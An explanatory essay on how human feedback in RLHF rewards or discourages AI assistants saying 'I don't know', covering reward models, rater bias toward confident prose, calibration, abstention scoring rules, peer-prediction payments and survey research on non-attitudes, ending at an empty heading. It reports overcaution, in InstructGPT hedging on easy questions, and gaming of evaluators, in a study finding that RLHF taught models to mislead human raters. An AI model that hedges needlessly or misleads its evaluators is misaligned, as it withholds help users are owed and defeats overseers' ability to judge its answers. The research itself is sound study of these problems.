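# Rewarding honest "I don't know" in human feedback for AI assistants

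## Two kinds of abstention in human feedback: the rater's and the assistant's

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word in very large collections of it. Their developers then train them further on the judgments of people who read an assistant's answers and say which are better. These judgments influence whether an assistant admits that it doesn't know an answer or makes one up.

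OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, all of them wrong. Suppose an assistant produces two candidate answers to a question about a little-known person's birthday, "September 10" and "I don't know", and a rater, a person paid to judge answers, must pick the better one. The date is wrong, but the rater has no way to check it and, unlike the assistant, no way to answer "I don't know", because the form has no box for that.

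Abstention means declining to give a substantive answer. In this example, both the rater and the assistant have reason to abstain, the rater from judging which answer is better and the assistant from stating the birthday. These are separate problems, but the way training uses raters' judgments connects them.

### From paired answers to a trained assistant

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. The model first learned to imitate answers that the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Each ranking gives between six pairs (for four answers) and 36 (for nine).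 The preference data are the records of which answer won each pair.

The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, on these data. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and training adjusts these numbers to predict the contractors' choices as well as possible. In the last step, the assistant writes answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No person grades these answers. If the reward model has learned to give a low score to "I don't know", the assistant will learn to avoid saying it.

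The link between rewards and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the prediction. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. If the wrong birthday has a reward of 1.5 and "I don't know" has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater picks the wrong birthday is about 73%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

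Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. With the rewards above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the date and 1.31 if the rater picked "I don't know". Over many similar pairs, the gap between the two rewards settles near the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the date. If they choose it in 80 pairs out of 100, the gap settles near ln(80/20), or about 1.39, whether or not the date is correct.

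### What happens when the rater cannot tell

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on raters who don't know the answer. Suppose 100 comparisons between a wrong date and "I don't know" are each judged by one rater. (This is realistic, since Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once because of cost.) In ten comparisons, the rater knows the date is wrong and picks "I don't know". In the other 90, the rater can't tell whether the date is right.

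| What the 90 uninformed raters do | Choices for the date | Choices for "I don't know" | Resulting reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toss a coin | 45 | 55 | 0.20 in favour of "I don't know" |
| Pick the date two times in three | 60 | 40 | 0.41 in favour of the date |
| Abstain, and the researchers drop their pairs | 0 | 10 | In favour of "I don't know", as large as training allows |

Uninformed raters who choose at random only weaken the signal, but they can reverse it if they favor the wrong answer. A small bias is enough here, because the wrong answer earns the higher reward once these raters pick the date more than about 56% of the time. Letting them abstain removes the problem, provided they notice that they cannot tell which answer is better.

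There is evidence that uninformed raters favour confident prose. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers annotated a subset themselves. The crowdworkers marked errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones, while the researchers marked them in 24.6% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers therefore judged the authoritative answers more accurate, although the researchers found errors in them about twice as often. The researchers' annotations are imperfect, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, but neither point explains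 why the crowdworkers got the order backwards.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to score overall quality and a different group to mark ten kinds of fault. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault did, and factual errors lowered it much less. This may be partly because refusals are easy to recognize, while raters have to look up a date to know it is false. Raters agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is full agreement) and less well on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). However, a competent assistant could do the tasks in the experiment, so the result shows that raters dislike unhelpful refusals and may overstate how much they dislike an honest "I don't know" about something obscure.

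*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* examines the effect only in raters, while *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) follows it through training. On question answering, RLHF raised human approval of the answers by 6.0% with a task-specific reward and by 9.4% with a general one, while correctness barely rose. The evaluators' error rate went from 42.9% to 58.5% with the task-specific reward, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with the general one. Reward models can have a similar bias. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that plain statements scored 4.03 on average and hedged ones −1.86.

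### Hallucination, calibration and over-abstention

For the assistant, "knowing" an answer means only that it can produce the answer reliably. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that the assistant presents as fact. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. A guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and "I don't know" has none, so guessing has the higher expected score on a test that counts only right answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scoring rewards unwarranted guessing in general. A rater who favours confident answers strengthens this incentive by scoring a wrong date above an admission of ignorance, when the test would give both zero.

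Guessing remains common. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions with a missing referent, such as "When was she born?" with no indication of who "she" was. Each model asked for clarification in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest. The guesses were wrong more often than answers to complete versions of the same questions, and the models hedged wrong guesses no more often than other wrong answers. The experiment does not isolate a cause, so it does not show how much of this behavior comes from human feedback.

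An assistant could avoid every hallucination by answering "I don't know" to everything. Abstaining on questions it could have answered correctly is called over-abstention. Abstention is honest when the rater or assistant lacks the knowledge or opinion asked for, and isn't just saving effort. A rater can't tell from a single "I don't know" whether the assistant's abstention is honest, and needs some evidence of what it would have answered otherwise. Asking the question several times helps, because three different birthdays for the same person are a good sign that the assistant doesn't know the right one. This test would miss a model that repeats the same wrong date every time.

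Another kind of evidence is the assistant's confidence, if that is worth anything. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, so that of all the answers given with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) writes as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

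To compute it, one sorts the $n$ answers by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width. For each bin $B_m$, one takes the share of correct answers, acc, and the average confidence, conf. The ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Researchers usually use 15 bins, according to *Beyond ECE* (2026). The example below has 100 invented answers and five bins, the lowest two of which are empty.

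| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 9 (45%) | 5 points | 1 point |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 18 (60%) | 10 points | 3 points |
| 80–100% | 50 | 90% | 35 (70%) | 20 points | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.14 (14 percentage points), and most of it comes from the answers with the highest confidence. But a low ECE is not enough for good abstention. This assistant gets 62 of 100 questions right. If it gave every answer a confidence of 62%, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the confidence to tell which questions it should have declined to answer.

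### Raters as survey respondents

Survey researchers have worked on the rater's half of the problem for decades, because people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that labelling, the paid work of attaching judgments to data, resembles a web survey. In both, people answer a series of questions, mostly with fixed answer choices, about facts (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or opinions (which response is more helpful?). Both need accurate answers from people who represent the relevant population, and both invite satisficing, which means settling for an adequate answer to save effort.

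They also list differences. A survey asks many different questions and ends when they run out, while labellers repeat much the same task and often carry on until they choose to stop. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, whereas labelling asks them to judge something else, although preference data blur this line because they often aim to capture personal opinion. A survey estimates a quantity in a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while labels are used to predict labels for cases no one has judged. This last difference matters for abstention. A pollster can publish the share of people who said "don't know" as a result, but a reward model must give every answer a number, so someone has to decide how to treat a rater's "don't know".

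Eckman and colleagues also borrow a four-step model of how people answer questions: people understand the question, search their memory, form an answer, and match it to one of the choices offered. The rater with the two birthday answers fails at the second step because they have nothing to retrieve. They fail again at the fourth because the form doesn't offer their true answer, "I don't know."

A rater may also have no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the survey researchers' term "non-attitudes" to ratings with no real preference behind them. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, one rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classed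 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. The 57% covers only inconsistent cases, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers also classified cases partly by content, counting a greeting as something nobody could have a view about, so the finding that generic exchanges produce non-attitudes is partly a result of their method.

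Inattention could also explain the raters' inconsistencies, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that these persist among raters who pass attention checks. They leave open the possibility that human feedback will matter less as developers turn to rewards that a program can verify, but note that preference data remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. An answer key would make the rater unnecessary for the birthday question, but the rater's ignorance does most harm on questions that have no key.

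### Two early interfaces

A rater may have no preference between two greetings, or may be unable to compare two answers because they cannot check a birthday. An early interface for human feedback gave raters a separate option for each case. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Raters could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as a half-and-half label, which pulls the clips' predicted rewards closer together, and excluded comparisons marked "unable to compare" from the data.

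"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is far better. The predicted probability of a choice therefore can't exceed 95%. This assumption accounts for careless clicks, which split evenly between the two clips, but not for raters who tend to pick the same side whenever they can't tell which clip is better.

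The InstructGPT interface had a "Skip" button next to "Submit". Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to skip tasks that were very unclear and, in general, evaluations for which they lacked the expertise, although some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. The interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the researchers dropped the ties before training the reward model, whereas the 2017 system had learned from a tie that two clips were about equally good. Eckman and colleagues describe InstructGPT's skip button as an exception among labelling tasks, many of which require a label even from someone who is unsure.

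The same project also tried to make the assistant honest about uncertainty by instructing contractors to reward "epistemic humility". The resulting model sometimes hedged on easy questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the unknown factors before saying that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible, because contractors may have favoured answers that hedged and the reward model learned this preference. If they are right, the contractors rewarded humble wording whether or not the model could have answered the question.

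## Theory: scoring rules under which honest abstention pays

A scoring rule can set the scores for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in advance, so that abstaining improves a respondent's expected score only when their answer is likely to be wrong. This avoids rewarding humble wording for its own sake. Here "respondent" means either an assistant answering a question or a rater judging an answer, since the arithmetic is the same for both.

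### The confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns $t$ points, where $t$ lies between 0 and 1. This $t$ is the abstention reward. A respondent whose best answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

points from answering, and gets $t$ for certain by abstaining. Answering therefore pays when $p > t$, and abstaining pays when $p < t$. The abstention reward doubles as the confidence threshold, the probability of being right above which answering scores better.

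Some exams deduct points for errors instead. A correct answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$. The expected score for answering is $p - L(1-p)$, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A respondent who is 60% sure should answer if $L = 1$, because answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, and abstain if $L = 3$, because answering then earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. Abstention rewards of 0.5 and 0.75 lead to the same two decisions, because the two systems differ only by shifting and stretching all the scores together, which never changes which choice has the higher expected score. Subtracting $t$ from the scores 1, $t$ and 0 and then dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$, the last of which equals $-L$ when $t = L/(1+L)$.

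Training experiments often use a ternary reward, which has three levels, such as 1 for a correct answer, $r$ for an abstention and −1 for an error. Answering then earns $2p - 1$ on average, so the threshold is $(1+r)/2$. An abstention reward of 0 may look like no reward at all, but on this scale it makes abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 50% sure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another version, in which answering earns $p - \tau$ on average for a threshold $\tau$. In every version, the threshold is the abstention score's position on the way from the wrong score to the correct one:

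$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{abstain} - \text{wrong}}{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}$$

| Scoring | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold | Setting for a 75% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstention reward | 1 | $t$ | 0 | $t$ | $t = 0.75$ |
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | $-L$ | $L/(1+L)$ | $L = 3$ |
| Ternary reward | 1 | $r$ | −1 | $(1+r)/2$ | $r = 0.5$ |
| Shifted reward | $1-\tau$ | 0 | $-\tau$ | $\tau$ | $\tau = 0.75$ |

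The scale still matters when averaging scores over several thresholds or adding them to other rewards. At a 90% threshold, a correct answer scores 0.1 points more than an abstention on the first scale and 1 point more on the second, where an error loses 9 points. For this reason, Moon (2026) gives results on both scales in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

Plain accuracy, which gives 1 point for a correct response and 0 for everything else, is the case $t = 0$, so a guess never scores lower than an abstention. Researchers at OpenAI prove that abstaining is never among the best choices under this rule, whatever the respondent believes about the right answer. On 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, an assistant that guesses can expect about 2.7 correct answers and 997 errors, so it scores about 2.7 points more than one that always abstains. With a penalty of 1 point per error,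 it would score about 995 points less.

### Chow's rule and stated thresholds

Chow (1970) derived this threshold in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for pattern recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the cost-based version. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs $d$, the system should reject whenever its chance of error exceeds $d$. The chance of error is $1-p$, so this is the earlier rule with $t = 1 - d$.

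Chow's rule also gives the fewest expected errors for any given number of rejections. If a system answers one question at 50% confidence and rejects another at 80%, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors without changing the number of answers. Chow's rule answers everything above a single threshold and rejects everything below it, so no swap can improve it.

Kalai and colleagues, in their 2026 *Nature* paper on accuracy and hallucination, propose writing the threshold into the question. As Moon restates the rule, the prompt tells the assistant to abstain if its probability of being correct is below, say, 75%, and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. In a 2025 preprint, the OpenAI researchers put the same idea in terms of penalties, with $L = t/(1-t)$. (They list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

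They have two reasons for stating the threshold. First, developers are unlikely to agree on one correct penalty, but they can agree on how to grade answers under a visible penalty, even if it is arbitrary. Second, if the penalty is hidden, a cautious assistant will do best on some tests and a bold one on others. If the prompt includes the penalty, a single assistant can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains, which the researchers call behavioural calibration.

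The theory also gives two checks on whether an assistant is following the rule. Moon points out that if an assistant's beliefs don't depend on the stated threshold, it should never answer more questions when the threshold rises, and it should never answer a question at 90% that it declined at 75%. An assistant can pass both checks and still be wrong about which questions it knows.

### From a threshold to a stated probability

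Whether a respondent answers or abstains shows only whether their confidence is above or below the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, respondents who are 76% or 99% sure both answer, and those who are 5% or 74% sure both say "I don't know". Asking the same question at thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% would place their confidence in one of four ranges. Respondents could instead be asked for the probability itself, but they would then need a reason to state it truthfully.

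A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score. The respondent gives an answer and a probability $q$ that it is right. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong. If the true probability is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

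The respondent's report does not affect the second term, $p(1-p)$. The first term is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. Someone who is 60% sure expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

Many scores that look reasonable lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance, $1-q$ for a right answer and $q$ for a wrong one. The same respondent would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so the score would reward exaggeration.

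The Brier score and the abstention threshold are closely related, since proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, as Moon notes. To see how, suppose the respondent states $q$ once, and a computer then applies it at every threshold between 0 and 1, answering wherever $q > t$ and abstaining elsewhere. Averaged over all the thresholds, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[c - (q-c)^2\right],$$

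where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is half the correctness score minus half the Brier penalty, plus a constant. Reporting $q = p$ must be best, because it leads to the right decision at every single threshold.

The correctness term matters when an assistant chooses its own answers. Under the Brier penalty alone, it could give an obviously wrong answer, state a confidence of 0%, and get a perfect score. With the correctness term added, the expected value of the bracket under honest reporting is $p^2$, so the assistant does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some training experiments use this combination as the reward.

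| Method | What someone who is 60% sure does | What their response reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain accuracy | Answers | Nothing about confidence |
| One threshold at 75% | Abstains | Confidence is below 75% |
| Thresholds at 25%, 50% and 75% | Answers at the first two, abstains at the third | Confidence is between 50% and 75% |
| Brier score | Answers and states 60% | Confidence is 60% |

Asking an assistant for an exact probability isn't always worthwhile. The incentive to be exact is weak, since a report that is ten percentage points off adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier penalty. A stated probability can also sound odd to a user, as in the OpenAI researchers' example of an assistant that says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. "I don't know" is more useful there, and a confidence threshold is enough to produce it.

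### Why pretraining leaves facts to guess

The OpenAI preprint contains a theorem about why pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, doesn't produce an assistant that knows everything and so never needs to abstain. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help a model work out another.

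The theorem uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, because this number indicates how many facts don't appear at all. Suppose a small text mentions birthdays ten times: three times for Ana, three for Ben, twice for Cem, and once each for Dot and Eve. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share, 20%, as the chance that the next mention will be of someone new. A model trained on this text has no information about a new person's birthday.

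For $N$ training examples, the theorem states that with probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here err is the pretrained model's rate of false answers, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by $N$. $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance in a finite sample. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's output and how often the training text fall among statements to which the model assigns relatively high probability. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

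In the researchers' example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is an approximation for very large collections. With $\delta = 0$, the formula gives a lower bound on the error rate of only about 7.7% for a million training examples and about 18% for 100 million. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, so it can't be strengthened much.

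The theorem assumes that every possible answer to a question is equally likely to be right, independently of all other questions. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training data contain no errors, and that the model faces the same mix of questions as in training. The researchers expect more errors when the data contain mistakes or the mix of questions differs. But if the facts follow a pattern, a model could infer some that it never saw, and the bound would not apply.

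The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. It would model ordinary text badly, so its $\delta$ would be large. Abstention therefore has to come mostly from later training, where the scoring rule determines whether abstaining scores better than guessing. Search reduces the number of unknown facts, but when it finds nothing, the assistant must still choose between guessing and abstaining.

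### Paying raters when there is no answer key

Everything so far requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for a rater's opinion about the friendlier of two greetings.

Peer prediction is a family of methods that pay respondents according to how their reports relate to other people's. Simply paying two raters whenever they agree doesn't work, because both can earn the maximum by always choosing the first answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this by paying only for agreement beyond chance. For tasks with two possible reports, a rater's pay on a shared task is

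$$R = A - \left[x y + (1-x)(1-y)\right].$$

The term $A$ is 1 if the two raters agree on the task and 0 otherwise. The numbers $x$ and $y$ are the shares of other tasks on which each rater gave the first of the two possible reports. The bracket is how often they would agree if each reported at random, independently, at those rates.

Suppose two raters compare pairs of answers in random order, with the better answer first half of the time. If each rater independently recognizes the better answer 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of pairs: both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%.

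| What both raters do | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Average pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge carefully | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Always pick the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium (no rater gains by changing strategy alone) and that no other equilibrium pays more. The fourth row departs from this result because it breaks the proof's assumption that a rater who makes no effort sees nothing useful and is right half the time by luck. Real raters can see at a glance which answer is longer or sounds more confident, and if others also go by this, they will agree far more often than chance. The formula then pays them more for a shared bias than for careful judgment. This is a serious weakness for preference data, given the evidence that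 raters mistake an authoritative tone for accuracy.

Checking raters against trusted experts would help, but it may take many checks. Suppose length is unrelated to quality and every other rater picks the longer answer. A careful rater earns 0.32 when compared with an equally careful expert and 0 when compared with another rater. A rater who picks the longer answer earns 0 when compared with the expert and 0.50 when compared with another rater. Careful work earns more only if experts supply over 61% of the comparisons, even before counting the effort it takes.

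The proof also requires each rater to do several tasks of the same kind without knowing whom the researchers will compare them with, so that raters can't collude. Each rater must be able to do better than chance by trying, and each task must have a true answer, although nobody needs to know it. The question "does this answer contain an error?" meets this last requirement better than "which reply is friendlier?".

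Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, design a payment for comparisons, including the preference data used in RLHF. They point out that comparisons are not interchangeable tasks, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C probably prefers A to C. Their method uses this link. Suppose a rater reports that answer A is better than answer B. The mechanism looks up two other raters, one who compared a third answer, C, with B and one who compared C with A. If A really is better than B, then C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The first rater's payment is

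$$s_i s_j - s_i s_k,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for "A beats B", $s_j$ is 1 for "C beats B" and $s_k$ is 1 for "C beats A", and each is −1 for the opposite report. The payment is 2, 0 or −2. If the rater thinks C has a 60% chance of beating B and a 40% chance of beating A, an honest report earns 0.4 on average and a false one loses 0.4. In tests on data about sushi preferences and music listening, honest reports had the stronger incentive even though the data did not fit the assumptions perfectly.

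Chen and colleagues assume that no two items are exactly tied and that every rater observes some preference, however noisy. This excludes raters who have no opinion. Such a rater would earn zero in expectation by guessing, and would also earn zero by choosing a "can't tell" button that counted as $s_i = 0$. The rater would therefore have no reason to prefer the button to a guess, and researchers would keep getting guesses in their data.

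Charging for wrong reports gives uninformed raters a reason to abstain. *Dwelling on the Negative* (Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2013) shows that negative payments can make people below a chosen quality level stay out while those above it take part and make an effort. The same idea works in the two-rater example if we subtract 0.1 from the pay for every judgment and pay nothing for abstaining. A rater who can't tell the answers apart now loses 0.1 by guessing, so abstaining is better, while a careful rater still earns 0.22. If the partner is right 90% of the time, judging pays for anyone who is right more than 62.5% of the time. If the partner is right only 70% of the time, the threshold rises to 75%. Unlike a threshold based on an answer key, this one depends on how good the other raters are, which a rater may not know.

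An abstention should earn a fixed amount and not count as a report to be matched. Suppose "not sure" were a third possible report, with the same payment for agreement beyond chance, and half of the pairs were long. Two raters who said "not sure" to every long pair and tossed a coin on the rest would agree on 75% of pairs, against 37.5% by chance. They would earn 0.375 each without evaluating any of the pairs, more than the careful raters' 0.32.

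Peer prediction also depends on what raters believe about one another. The classical proofs assume a shared prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely the possible answers and reports are. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, calls this assumption the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace a shared prior. This diversity would not remove a bias towards confident prose if everyone in the pool had it.

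### Risk, effort and misjudged confidence

The threshold rule assumes that respondents care only about their average score, but people often dislike risk. Suppose a rater values a payment at its square root, so that a second dollar is worth less than the first. An abstention reward of 0.5 is then worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so this rater will answer only when at least 71% sure, instead of 50%. Someone who enjoys gambling would answer even when less than 50% sure. Attitudes to risk matter less for an assistant, because standard reinforcement learning trains it to increase its average reward.

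Effort is a bigger problem, because the rule can reward abstention that isn't honest. Suppose a rater is asked which of two dates is right and earns 1 point for a correct answer or 0.6 for abstaining. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. Looking up the answer would make the rater 80% sure, but the work is as unpleasant as losing 0.35 points, so looking it up is worth a net 0.45 and the rater will abstain. Without the option to abstain, the rater would have guessed, so the option keeps a random guess out of the data but doesn't produce the judgment the researchers wanted.

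Scaling up both payments by the same factor can fix this without changing the threshold. If both double, looking the date up is worth 1.6 − 0.35 = 1.25, while abstaining is worth 1.2, so the rater looks it up. Answering still takes 60% confidence to be worthwhile. The ratio of the payments sets the threshold, and their size determines how much effort is worth making. Dasgupta and Ghosh include a scaling factor in their payments for this purpose. Penalizing an assistant for long reasoning similarly discourages effort, and an abstention reward that is large compared with the gain from a correct answer could then teach the assistant to give up early.

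A respondent who misjudges $p$ will respond to the incentive and still choose badly. Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time on questions where it is 90% sure. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, it will answer them all, expecting an average of 0.9 points but getting 0.6, less than it would have earned by abstaining. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of success. Moon adds that the model has to compare its estimate of that chance with the stated threshold. An assistant may instead abstain more just because the prompt mentions abstaining.

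Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities are wrong, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and a separate threshold for each class can do better. An assistant that is overconfident about birthdays but accurate about capital cities might need a higher threshold for birthdays. Setting such thresholds requires testing the assistant on questions with known answers to find out where it is overconfident.

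Finally, someone has to choose $t$. If a wrong answer does $L$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be $L/(1+L)$. That might be 50% for a trivia question, where an error does little harm, and 99% for a drug dose, where an error could do 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The OpenAI researchers agree that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They also acknowledge that three categories are too few. A birthday that is one day off is marked wrong, just like one that is fifty years off, and "sometime in autumn", which may be the most honest answer available, has no obvious score.

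## Opinion surveys: experiments on offering a don't-know option

A don't-know option can keep guesses out of the data, but it can also let people avoid the work of answering. Since the 1970s, survey researchers have tried to measure both effects by offering the option to some respondents and not others. Opinion questions have no answer key, so researchers judge the answers indirectly, for example by whether people answer the same way twice or how sure they feel.

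### Two explanations of "don't know"

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers asked the same group of Americans the same policy questions. The political scientist Philip Converse noticed that the national totals barely moved, although many individuals switched sides. Smith (1981) reports in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the research that followed, that the correlation between answers two years apart was only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Answers four years apart agreed about as well. If people had been changing their minds, one would expect more change over the longer period.

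Converse (1964) concluded that many of the answers were non-attitudes, which people with no opinion picked at random. His "black-and-white" model divides the public into people whose opinions never change and people who in effect toss a coin each time. Suppose 40 out of 100 people have a fixed opinion on a yes-or-no question and 60 guess. Between the first and second interviews, 30 of the guessers change sides and 30 repeat their answer by luck, so 70 people look consistent. In the third interview, 55 of these 70 should give the same answer again: the 40 with opinions and half of the lucky guessers. The 30 who changed sides should be equally likely to give either answer. The model's predictions were almost perfect for a question about electric power and housing, and fairly close for the others.

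Other researchers interpreted the same interviews differently. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, because someone with a stable opinion can still answer differently from one occasion to the next. Others blamed the vagueness of the questions. Smith considers the division into two groups too sharp, since a person may understand an issue, have no prior view of it, and form a sincere opinion on the spot. Similarly, a rater who gives the same reply two different scores may have no preference, or may have one that is hard to express on the scale provided.

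In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed another explanation, satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is easy to give. He argued that people are more likely to do this when the task is difficult, when they lack ability, such as skill at recalling and combining relevant information, or when they lack motivation, for example because they are tired or uninterested in the topic. *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) describes two degrees of satisficing. In the weak form, people think briefly and accept the first answer that seems good enough. In the strong form, they skip the thinking, and a don't-know option gives them an acceptable way to do this even if they have an opinion.

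Both explanations predict more "don't know" answers when the form offers the option, so we can't distinguish between them by counting these answers. The table is based mainly on a comparison in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024).

| What happens when the form offers the option | If people without opinions choose it | If people with opinions choose it to save effort |
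| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency of the remaining answers over time | Rises, because there are fewer random answers | Stays about the same |
| Split between support and opposition | Moves away from 50–50 | Stays about the same |
| Confidence of those who still answer | Rises | No clear prediction |
| Who chooses the option | Poorly informed people, mostly on obscure issues | Tired, uninterested or less able people, mostly on difficult questions |

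The groups in the bottom row overlap. Someone who knows nothing about the estate tax probably has no opinion on it, and would find it hard work to form one. People may also say "don't know" to hide an opinion. Elkjær and Wlezien cite evidence that the option let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration.

### How many people change their answer

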